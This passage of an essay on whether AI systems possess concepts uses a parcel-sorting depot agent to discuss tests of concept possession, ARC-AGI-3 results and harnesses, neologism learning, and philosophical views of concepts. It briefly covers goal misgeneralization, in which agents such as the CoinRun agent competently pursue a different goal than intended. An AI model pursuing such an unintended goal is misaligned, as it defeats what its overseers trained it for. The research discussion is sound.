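But failures are often not independent. In Li and colleagues' study, the 14 most competent fast systems all got every fact right and still chose wrongly in the same 141 situations. No such overlap would be expected by chance, so something about those situations caused all the systems to fail. Repeating a test therefore adds little evidence unless the conditions change. If an unreadable label format causes the depot's agent to fail one pair, it will cause the agent to fail the next four as well, and the five failures will be little more evidence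 than one.

Scoring the agent by the rival concept also helps. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this to check that agents with low scores were competently pursuing a different goal and hadn't just broken down. If the depot's agent fails by the glass rule but gets every parcel right by the sticker rule, the staff know that it can read the features and work the belts, but not whether it registers glass.

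A reasonable rule is that repeated failure counts against possession when:

1. the agent passes matched tests that make the same demands apart from the concept;
2. it keeps failing when the judge changes the wording, the answer format and the time for reasoning, although the same changes help an agent known to have the concept;
3. probes and interventions find no more in it than in a copy that never learned the concept;
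4. it needs about as much training to acquire the concept as that copy does.

If all four hold, the judge should say that the agent lacks the concept, and anyone who disagrees should name in advance a condition under which the agent will apply it. With a closed model, a judge may be able to check only the first two, and should then conclude only that the agent doesn't apply the concept under any of the conditions tried.

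The CoinRun agent meets the first condition, since it cleared the obstacles in level after level while running past the coins. Langosco and colleagues didn't compare its activations or relearning speed with those of an agent that had never seen a coin. Their results therefore support the claim that the agent doesn't pursue coins, but leave open whether it could recognise one.

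## Applying, acquiring and keeping a concept

Suppose the judge has settled all this, and the depot's agent really does sort by glass. In July the insurer changes its terms, and heavy parcels now need the padded belt whatever they contain. The staff correct the agent for weeks, as they did before, but it goes on sorting by glass because in the spring an engineer switched off the procedure that updates its weights. The agent had learned the concept, but it was a mistake to infer from this that it could learn another.

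Wu separates five things that "it learned the concept" could mean. Each needs its own evidence and leaves a further claim open:

| What the evidence shows | What one can then say | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracking*: an internal state responds to instances in various forms and affects behaviour | The agent recognises instances in forms like those | It could learn to recognise something new |
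| *Applying*: the agent has a criterion and a sound procedure for using it | It will be right about cases nobody has tried, within the procedure's domain | It could have found the criterion itself |
| *Acquiring from a description*: the agent repeatedly takes up new criteria that somebody states in full | It can learn these by being told | It could learn them from examples |
| *Acquiring from examples*: the agent repeatedly works out new criteria from enough labelled cases | It can learn criteria of that kind from examples | It could choose informative examples for itself |
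| *Keeping*: the agent still uses the concept after a stated interruption | It retains concepts through interruptions like that one | It would retain them for longer, or without the same resources |

The claims in the last column may all be true of a particular agent, but they don't follow from the earlier entries in their rows.

Tracking and applying are easy to confuse. Wu counts the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence of tracking. The clock method for addition modulo 113 is evidence of applying, because researchers know the procedure.

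The five are separate abilities rather than levels of a single one. An agent might keep a map for years without being able to make one, or make an accurate map and lose it as soon as somebody clears its memory.

### Two systems that no application test can separate

Wu's main example uses devices that may or may not have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, which allows 16 kinds of device. The target concept is one of six criteria. Three labelled devices are enough to tell which, because each criterion gives them a different set of labels:

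| Criterion | Device with gate, shield and charge | Device with trigger and gate | Device with gate and charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | no | no | no |
| Trigger or gate, and charge | yes | no | yes |
| Trigger and no shield | no | yes | no |
| Trigger or gate, and no shield | no | yes | yes |
| Charge and no shield | no | no | yes |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | yes | yes | yes |

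Two systems start with the criterion "trigger and charge" and classify all 16 kinds correctly. Somebody then changes the target to "trigger or gate, and charge" and shows both systems devices with the new labels.

The updating system keeps a list of the criteria that still fit. A "yes" for the device with a gate, a shield and a charge leaves only the new target and "at least two". A "no" for the device with just a trigger and a gate rules out "at least two". The system adopts the remaining criterion and will accept a device with only a gate and a charge, although nobody has labelled one. The fixed system receives the same labels but keeps its old criterion, so it still rejects that device.

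Before the new labels arrived, no test of the old concept could have told these systems apart. Wu's proof describes each system by a stored criterion *r*, a procedure *v* that applies it, and a procedure *U* that updates it when evidence arrives. The answer to a question *x* is

v(r, x).

The two systems have the same *r* and *v*, and *U* doesn't appear in the formula, so they give the same answers to all 16 questions and to any longer series made up of them.

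This assumes that answering a question doesn't change the stored criterion. If an examiner reveals the right answer after each question and checks whether later answers improve, the exam tests acquisition, even if its questions look the same. If the agent at the depot sorted 29,956 parcels without a mistake, that would support a very strict claim about the glass rule, but it wouldn't show whether the agent could learn the heavy-parcel rule.

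A system can apply what it has stored in inventive ways and still be unable to learn. In the example that gives Wu's paper its title, two systems store the same map of six places and use the same search procedure. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes that the mapmaker never considered. They then receive reports on all 15 possible connections between six places in a new environment. One system draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps using the old one.

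### Learning by being told, asking badly and forgetting

Wu varies the example to separate the other kinds of acquisition. Suppose the fixed system gains a parser that can install any of the six criteria when somebody states it in full. It can now install "charge and no shield" and apply it correctly to every device, but it still can't learn from labelled examples. Valiant wouldn't call this learning, because somebody supplied the program. Wu counts it as real acquisition that requires a description. A chatbot that reads the complete rules of a new board game and then plays legally has shown this kind of acquisition, but it hasn't shown that it could work out the rules by watching.

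Suppose two systems learn equally well from examples, and each may ask for the labels of 16 devices. One asks about every kind of device once. The other asks 16 times about a device with none of the four features. All six criteria reject that device, so the second system can't tell from the answers which criterion is the target. If an examiner had picked the examples, both systems would have passed.

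A similar pair of systems illustrates forgetting. Both learn the new criterion and answer every question correctly until the session ends. One then saves the new criterion, and the other returns to "trigger and charge". To detect the difference, a judge has to ask about one of the 2 kinds, out of 16, on which the old and new criteria disagree, which are those with a gate and a charge but no trigger. A judge who chose a kind at random would miss the forgetting seven times in eight.

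### What the proofs establish

These constructions prove that a system can apply a concept perfectly without being able to acquire a new one, and that it can learn from descriptions without being able to learn from examples. They don't show that any real model is limited in this way. Wu acknowledges that some of the example systems fail only because their definitions make them fail. That would be a decisive objection to a claim about real models, but the systems only have to be possible to show that one ability doesn't entail another.

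A system's success in applying a concept can still be evidence that it can acquire one. It would be good evidence if most systems that could apply concepts could also acquire them. Wu also accepts inferring a general ability to learn from a long series of successes, if that ability best explains them and the series includes some learning. A system with fixed weights may still learn. Wu cites work by von Oswald and colleagues on attention mechanisms, a standard part of language models, that carry out something like a training step while they process a prompt.

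The proofs are elementary, but they are useful for checking how people describe results. For example, the interventions on Othello-GPT do not show whether the trained network could learn another game from examples. Puzzles like those in ConceptARC do test whether a system can learn from examples, because nobody states the rule.

It is also a mistake to give an agent too little credit when it fails. An agent that can't make maps but can use them may still be able to tell places apart, because using a map requires that too.

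### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, drew a related distinction between skill, which is how well a system performs a task, and intelligence in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a developer can produce high skill at one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

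Wu's examples concern whether a system can acquire a criterion at all, whereas Chollet's measure concerns how much experience it needs. The updating system and an agent that fills in a 16-line table will both end up classifying every device correctly, but the updating system needs at most three well-chosen labels and the table-filling agent needs 16. Part of that advantage comes from the list of six criteria that somebody gave the updating system, so a fair comparison has to allow for what each learner knew beforehand.

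It is difficult to show that a commercial model acquired a concept during a test rather than in training. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the prompt used to test Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had no key matching the two. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls this strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. A developer could go further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the checked solutions, perhaps millions of times. The model would then already have the skill needed for many supposedly new puzzles.

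### Learning a game by playing it

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make such preparation less useful. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, but is not told what the controls do or how to win. The games draw on ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and pursuit, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The private games, which count for the official score, use largely different mechanics from the public ones. The Foundation considered including a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it.

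Scoring depends on efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the human figure. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first.

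The score doesn't separate slow learning from incomplete learning. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions gets 25%. One that matches people on the first two levels but never completes the third gets 20%. The scores are close, but only the first agent has worked out the whole game.

Only actions in the game count. If an agent writes a simulation of the game and tries a thousand moves in it, those moves don't count. Earlier training doesn't count either, just as earlier experience doesn't count for people.

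When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored much higher in September. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

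A high score on this test is evidence that a player can do more than acquire a concept from examples, because it also has to choose which moves to try. A system like the one that kept asking about the same device would make no progress. The 100% score is therefore strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its adapter, can discover the rules of new games of this kind by investigating them itself. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Later levels also build on earlier ones, so a player has to retain what it learns until the game ends. The test doesn't measure whether the player retains anything afterwards.

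GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. The baseline came from about 500 members of the public who hadn't been chosen for skill at puzzles.

A judge can also compare GPT-6 Astra's notes with the actual rules of a game. In one game, the model wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stood for mechanisms of different colours.

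### Which part did the learning

GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost 30 points higher with its adapter, which raises the question of whether the model itself learned the games or only the combination of model and memory did. Wu distinguishes three things an outside resource might do for a model: supply the finished concept, preserve a concept the model worked out, or do part of the working out. ARC-AGI-3 has examples of all three.

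The Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human solutions. People learned those games, so the score is no evidence that any model used in the harness learned them.

The adapter for OpenAI's models preserves what the model has worked out but contains no game rules. The model therefore seems to deserve most of the credit for finding the rules, and to share credit with the adapter for keeping them.

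In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that takes on some of the inference. Schema has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99% on the easier public games without any change to their weights. When Opus scored below 80 on a game, the team replayed it with Fable and kept the better score. The result is good evidence that a method of investigation can make a great difference, but it gives little reason to think the models would have adopted the method unprompted.

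GPT-6 Astra did something similar with less direction when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze-like game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it saw. Separate software ran these programs, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A gap between two scores doesn't show which of these roles a resource played. With one specially built harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model could already perceive the grids and issue moves, since it needed only the right strategy to solve the first game. Someone has to read the harness to find out who supplied that strategy.

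Evaluators disagree about which configuration to test. ARC Prize wants a common, minimal setup in which the model decides what to write down, because that allows fair comparisons and because a future general AI should be able to cope with it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replies that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also favour testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and the parts may not be separable. They admit that this is awkward, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing the whole system can also hide the ability being tested. For example, a system that can search the internet will do well on history questions, but its answers won't show what it remembers.

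A judge can usually avoid taking sides by reporting the configuration and what each part contributed. If a staff member wrote the line "glass: padded belt" in the depot agent's notes file, the file supplied the concept, but if the agent wrote it after a week of corrections, the file only preserved what the agent had worked out. The agent sorts the same way in both cases, so the judge has to check who wrote the line.

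### Keeping a concept without changing the weights

Burnell and colleagues distinguish failures of learning, where an agent can recall old facts but can't update them, from failures of memory, where it learns something and later loses it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low when the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action. The low score was at least partly due to a failure of memory, so a judge who attributed it to a failure of learning would have underestimated the model.

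External files can supply the missing memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the ARC Prize 2026 competition that learned each game only through its context and its own files. The agents tested guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then recorded which rules they had confirmed, which they had ruled out, and any reusable scripts. The files remained when the context filled up and a new one began. The best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games.

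An agent's files can outlast its context, so anyone claiming that it has retained a concept should specify what interrupted it (a full context, a restart or new training) and which files survived. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a context, and argue that a robust system should continue learning and retain what it learns.

### Teaching a model a new word

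Another way to make a concept last is to store it as a word. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes *neologism learning*, in which researchers add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary. They train only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input. The model can then use the concept in any later conversation that contains the word.

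In an early experiment, Hewitt's team trained a new word for Google's Gemma-3-4B on very short, single-sentence answers. The training prompts ended by using the word to ask for that kind of answer. The researchers then asked the model for synonyms of the word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". They took this for a failure, since they had expected something like "concise".

To check the suggested word, "lack", the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. When they asked for a "lack answer" giving a recipe for tiramisu, the recipe itself was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." An explicit request for a single sentence didn't produce the same clipped tone, so "lack" described the new word better, for this model, than the researchers' own description did. "Lack" also worked to some extent on a larger Google model, Gemini-2.5-Pro,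 which normally gives long, formatted answers. Hewitt calls such words *machine-only synonyms*.

Models can also describe a new word at greater length. After training on examples of incorrect answers, Gemma wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The model had turned the examples into a general description in English. The plug-in test then checks whether that description alone can produce the behaviour, so it tests whether a concept can be acquired from a description.

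Passing the test shows that a description works as an instruction to the model, but not that it is accurate in ordinary English. Someone who read "lack" without trying it on the model would not guess that it meant very short answers. The result also depends on what the researchers measure. If they compare only answer length, the test could miss other differences between two words that both make answers short.

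It is also unclear how much the model learned. Training changes only the embedding, so it may just have found an input that elicits something the model could already do, much as the image generators could draw a small blue circle before ordinary prompts produced one. Gemma could presumably write short answers before there was a new word for them. To show that a new word carries a new concept, researchers would have to teach a concept that no ordinary prompt or existing word can elicit. Hewitt adds that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned in this way, and asks whether they describe it less well when particular words reveal less of the concept.

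## Whether passing the tests amounts to having the concept

Suppose the depot's agent has passed every test so far. It sorts all 16 kinds of parcel correctly, changing its internal glass reading changes the belt it chooses, and its training record shows that it worked out the rule from the staff's corrections. A philosopher could accept all this and still deny that the agent has the concept *glass*, which it would need to have the concept *contains glass*. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and consider them crucial to categorisation, inference, memory, learning and decision-making. Sorting parcels is categorisation, but philosophers disagree about how many other abilities a thinker needs to have a concept.

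### Sorting and inferring

The least demanding requirement is being able to tell instances from non-instances. If someone regularly took tables for chairs, we would have little reason to think they had the concept *chair*. By this standard, the agent has its concept, at least for the depot's parcels.

Robert Brandom's counterexample is a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may sort colours as well as a person does, but Brandom denies that it has the concept *red*, because squawking "red" doesn't commit it to any other claim. A person who calls a ball red has to accept that the ball is coloured and that it isn't green.

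Christopher Peacocke makes the requirement more exact. He defines a concept by its *possession condition*, which states what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find three steps compelling without deriving them from anything else:

1. from *p* and *q*, taken separately, to *p and q*;
2. from *p and q* to *p*;
3. from *p and q* to *q*.

Someone who accepted "it's raining and it's cold" but saw no reason to accept "it's cold" would seem to lack the concept *and*, rather than to be wrong about the weather.

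Nobody has a list like that for *glass*. Most people would infer that a glass vase can shatter, but far fewer would infer that it was made from sand. If every inference counts, hardly any two people share the concept, and if only some count, someone has to specify which ones.

Jerry Fodor avoided the problem by not requiring any inferences for having a concept. McGinn reports in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that, for Fodor, having the concept *prime number* is being able to think about prime numbers "as such". McGinn objects that concepts are more basic than any ability, including the ability to think. A judge applying Fodor's condition would still need a way to find out whether the agent thinks about glass as such or only about whatever triggers a positive scanner reading.

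By Brandom's standard, the agent is in much the same position as the parrot. The only step it takes from "contains glass" is to start the padded belt. One could call that a practical inference, but the agent can't go on to "this might shatter" or "this isn't made entirely of wood". A chatbot can draw hundreds of such conclusions about glass, so it meets this standard far better than the agent does, even if it has never sorted a parcel.

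### Recombining concepts, and using them when the thing is absent

Gareth Evans proposed the *generality constraint*, which says that someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, anyone who can think "this box is heavy" and "that vase is glass" should be able to think "this box is glass" and "that vase is heavy". If a creature could have only one thought about glass, we would have no reason to treat *glass* as a separate part of that thought.

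*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) observes that a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that this is not a coincidence, and that neural networks didn't explain it.

Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way to meet Evans's constraint. An animal that can register that a fruit is green and that a bug is blue meets the weaker version if it would register a blue fruit when it saw one. It meets the stronger version only if it can combine the ideas without a blue fruit in front of it. Camp also expects the animal to be able to make some use of the combination. If its other knowledge implied that blue fruit is worth picking, but it could do nothing with the information that a fruit was blue, its thought would be less general than it seemed.

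The depot's agent meets the weaker version within its four features, because it will register a heavy parcel with glass whenever one arrives. It fails the stronger version, because nothing happens inside it between parcels. A member of staff can wonder whether the padded belt will cope with the Christmas glassware even when no parcel is there. The Sokoban agent comes closer, because its plans represent pushes it hasn't made yet, though only on the current board. A medical chatbot could go further. If a patient mentions a rash, it might consider shingles, which the patient hasn't brought up, and choose its next question to test that idea.

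These requirements concern what a thinker can do. Camp doesn't require the thinker's representations to have reusable parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn do. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) explains that they meant systematicity to be a property of the representations themselves. By their standard, an agent that uses a 16-line table would fail if the eight lines for parcels with glass had no part in common, however well it sorted. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) says that many benchmarks assume this stricter kind of systematicity but measure only behaviour. To claim that *glass* is a reusable part of the agent's states, a judge needs interventions as well as test scores.

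### People who sort badly and still have the concept

All these requirements describe the individual thinker. Many philosophers now hold that what someone's concepts are about also depends on other people and on the surroundings, a view called *externalism*. Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still applies to all and only elms, because he relies on other speakers who can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, most people who wear gold rings don't need to know how to test for gold, because a few others do.

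Putnam's claim is about words. He says that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, and concludes that something other than the concept must fix what each word applies to. Tyler Burge extended the point to thoughts in 1979, with an argument in three steps:

1. A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true, and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* recounts, the man gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong.
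2. Now imagine the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community, according to the passage of Burge's paper in MIT's course material, he lacks some and probably all of the beliefs that we would report with the word "arthritis".

The man is internally the same in both cases, so the difference must come from his community. If Burge is right, the man had the concept *arthritis* even while he was misapplying it.

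One could reply that the man had a private concept that covered thighs, so what he told the doctor was true. But then it's odd that he backed down instead of saying that this was what he meant by the word. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks the argument shows far less than people on either side have claimed. Still, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that by the early 21st century few philosophers denied Burge's general view. Willingness to be corrected presumably isn't always enough, though. A man who thought arthritis was a dance would be a poor candidate for having the concept, even if he accepted whatever his doctor told him.

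So accurate sorting isn't necessary for having a concept, and Putnam's best-known example suggests it isn't sufficient either. On an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth would have sorted any samples the same way, but Oscar's "water" applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

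The same could happen at the depot. Suppose the company sends a copy of the agent to a country that uses a clear resin instead of glass, and connects it to a scanner that detects resin. The original and the copy have identical weights and both sort perfectly, but the original responds to glass and the copy to resin. A judge couldn't tell which is which even after examining both networks completely, and would have to look at the scanners and the parcels.

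### Whether a machine can defer

Deference doesn't obviously require a human mind. On one account, a thinker defers if it is disposed to change how it uses a concept to follow the experts. A medical chatbot might correctly describe a tattoo as an ink mark on the skin, but also call a marker-pen drawing on a patient's skin a tattoo. If the patient corrects it and it then stops using "tattoo" for such drawings, it has done roughly what Burge's patient did.

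The disposition to accept corrections has to be selective. If any customer can persuade a chatbot that a wooden crate is glass, the chatbot is following whoever spoke last rather than how experts use the word. A judge could test for this by offering the chatbot good and bad corrections, then checking which ones it accepts and whether it applies them to new examples.

Fodor and Ruth Millikan describe another way to share concepts, by using other people as instruments. If you always tell me when you hear a curlew, my thoughts about curlews can track curlews even though I can't recognise the call. A chatbot could track headaches in the same way, through what patients tell it.

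A sceptic could answer that a language model's only function is to continue text, so it needs to represent words but not headaches. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, answered 64.3% of the questions on one trivia test correctly, but that could be because true sentences are common in its training text. The objection is weaker against current chatbots. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that developers go on to train models to follow instructions and solve problems. A model trained to diagnose illnesses has a function that concerns more than text.

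The depot's agent is a much weaker candidate. Burge's patient defers by using a public word and accepting that others know better what it covers. The agent changed its sorting to match the staff's corrections, but it has no word for glass and no way to treat anyone as an authority. The staff adjusted it much as they might recalibrate a set of scales, and once an engineer switched off the updates, it could no longer follow corrections.

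### What makes it a glass detector

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what makes a network a stop-sign detector. Training shows only that the network responds to some property, S, that most of the stop-sign pictures had and most of the others lacked. S may be so complicated that no human language has a word for it. Small changes to a picture, some invisible to people, can remove S while leaving the stop sign clear, so that the network no longer responds to it.

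A simpler approach is to drop the question of whether the agent has the concept. On what Cappelen and Dever call the "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view, we can treat a network's blinking light as evidence of a stop sign without claiming that the light means anything. They reply that this requires the network to be reliable. If we know only that the light and stop signs went together in training, we have little reason to expect them to go together in new cases. They also suspect that a full theory of reliability would be close to a theory of content anyway. Their reply seems too strong for the depot, where tests on random parcels can establish that the agent is reliable on ordinary parcel traffic without any theory of what its states mean.

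Their own theory is externalist. They hold that what an AI system's states are about depends on things like the system's causal history, and that no one can discover it by examining the system's computations alone. One of their examples is SmartCredit, an imaginary program trained on credit scores from human assessors. Its outputs are about credit risk partly because they derive from the assessors' judgements.

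This creates a difficulty for the agent that follows stickers, because its sorting record fits two descriptions. Staff produced its training labels by judging whether parcels contained glass, so an externalist could say that its state is about glass and that it is mistaken about unmarked tumblers, just as Burge's patient was mistaken about arthritis. The other description is that it has the concept *carries a warning sticker* and makes no mistakes.

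Cappelen and Dever discuss a bank that asks a financial adviser to find a rule for approving loans that will improve its finances. If the adviser says that he looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, he has told the bank why he looks for a certain property, but not which property it is. Likewise, the staff's aim of protecting glass explains why the agent came to follow stickers, but the agent still follows stickers. Burge's patient differs because he would drop his own rule once he learned that the experts used another. Unless the agent is similarly willing to change its rule, calling its behaviour a mistake about glass credits it with the staff's concept.

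### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from what happens inside a model. They take understanding to be a matter of grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers:

1. *Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. They look for a feature that is sensitive, specific and causally effective, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They also cite a feature for transit infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.
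2. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features to represent facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. As evidence, they accept interventions that locate where a model retrieves a fact, and cases like Othello-GPT, where a model keeps its picture of a changing board up to date.
3. *Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. Their main evidence is the network that adds on a clock face, because it replaced its memorised sums with a procedure that works for all of them.

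Having a concept belongs to the first tier. Any good predictor will contain states that correlate with things in the world, so Beckmann and Queloz count a state as a representation only if its causal role helps explain the model's success. They add that it must be possible to use a concept incorrectly. On one theory, training can give a state the function of representing the bridge by selecting that state for its effects, and the state is then in error when something else activates it.

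The depot's agent does badly on the first tier, and its sorting score doesn't show why. Conceptual understanding would consist in treating a tumbler, a mirror and a jam jar as the same kind of thing, although they look very different. The scanner does that before the agent receives anything. If anything at the depot has connected the many appearances of glass, it is the scanner, or the scanner and the agent together.

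Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of sophisticated and crude mechanisms that run side by side, and they don't think it understands as people do. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, when simpler methods are enough. Other researchers found a circuit in a language model that correctly determines whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being fruit. A model can therefore have a concept that plays little part in a particular answer.

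### Causes, contact and correction

Some philosophers think the most important connections are causal. On this view, someone who understands *glass* has some idea of why it breaks, and a feature that merely groups glass objects together isn't enough. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, gives a related warning in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*. He and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and it gave accurate routes 99% of the time. When they reconstructed the map its answers implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal routes through the grid.

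That is good evidence that a network can answer accurately without a coherent picture of the world. But networks can form a fairly coherent one, and Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is one example. A causal requirement may also be too strict for having a concept, as opposed to understanding it well. People had the concept *water* for thousands of years before anyone could explain why it boils.

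A second group holds that having a concept requires contact with the world. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, tells the Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". We assume that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain.

*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) turns this into an argument about text. It describes two communities in worlds so different that they share no concepts. By coincidence, they have the same number of concepts, the same vocabulary, and the same probabilities of one word given another. A model would learn exactly the same thing from either community's text, so nothing it learned could determine which world its words were about.

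Putnam's work suggests a reply. Nothing inside Oscar determines whether "water" is about H₂O or XYZ either, but his word is about H₂O because of where he lives. A model trained on our text got its words from people who were talking about our world, not from the other community. So the argument shows that statistics alone don't determine what words refer to, but not that a model's words refer to nothing. Putnam might have resisted this use of his ideas. He asked whether an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill has drawn Churchill, and thought most people would say no. But the ant's track has no connection with Churchill, whereas a model's sentences about him derive from those of people who knew him.

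Defenders of language models can also question how much contact with the world a concept requires. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) argues that meaning can arise from relationships among concepts, and that models can learn these relationships from language. Helen Keller, deaf and blind from infancy, presumably understood the word "red". A sceptic can reply that she could still connect the word with things she touched, tasted and smelled.

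A model's lack of contact with the world may still leave gaps in what it infers. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that the person would expect chocolate. When the bag was transparent, the model often failed to infer that the person would know it held popcorn, which anyone who had looked through glass would realize. Many of these errors disappeared when researchers spelled out in the text what transparency implied. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and many newer models also accept images.

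Contact with real objects alone clearly isn't enough for an agent to have a concept. Unlike a text-only chatbot, the depot's agent gets every reading from a real parcel, but all it can do with glass is choose a belt for it.

A third demand is that the agent belong to a practice in which people correct one another. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Brandom to argue that a speaker has to make commitments that others can challenge, and bear the consequences of losing their trust. When a chatbot makes a mistake, people judge the answer and are held responsible for the damage. Fenoglio insists that the condition concerns a speaker's position in the practice, so no behaviour could show that a machine had met it, however capable the machine became. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

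Beckmann and Queloz mention a less demanding view, on which using a concept requires only that others can assess the use as correct or incorrect. Chatbots plausibly meet that condition, and so does the depot's agent. The disagreement is over whether a concept user must also do some of the assessing. Fenoglio's stricter condition explains well who is responsible for a broken tumbler. But if having *glass* requires meeting it, then two systems could have the same behavior and internal workings, yet only one would have the concept, because only that one is held to account. This result is awkward. Externalists can't object to it in principle, since Burge's patient and his double also differ only in their communities, but in Burge's case the community determines which concept the man has, not whether he has one.

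### All or nothing

The disagreement would be easier to manage if having a concept came in degrees, and people do talk that way. Chen and colleagues' review of machine understanding describes image recognition systems that seem to have "some understanding" of objects. In *Metaphysics of concepts*, Bulov takes a concept to be a bundle of abilities, in which one managing ability coordinates the others, and argues that this helps to explain partial possession. A thinker could then have more or fewer of the abilities in the bundle.

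Burge's patient shows why having a concept can't be entirely a matter of degree. He understands arthritis imperfectly, but his belief that he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong only because it is fully about arthritis and not about some vaguer ailment. People can master a concept to different degrees, but which concept they are using may well be all or nothing.

Mastery can be measured, at least in part. To measure recombination, *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) proposes comparing a model's accuracy on familiar cases with its accuracy on new combinations of the same parts. By this measure, a model that fell from 98% to 83% would recombine less freely than one that fell from 90% to 88%, despite its higher accuracy on familiar cases. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) uses Robert Hadley's distinction between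 weak and strong systematicity. A weakly systematic learner needs to have met each word in every position where it can occur, while a strongly systematic one can handle a known word in a new position.

A single overall score would hide too much, as a comparison between Putnam and the depot's agent makes clear:

| Ability | Putnam, with *elm* | The depot's agent, with *glass* |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Can't tell elms from beeches | Gets all 16 kinds right |
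| Inference | Knows that an elm is a tree, has roots and can burn | Chooses a belt |
| Recombination | Can combine *elm* with any other concept he has | Only with three other features of the parcel in front of it |
| Use in the thing's absence | Can plan to plant one | None |
| Deference | Accepts correction from people who know trees | None, though staff can retrain it |

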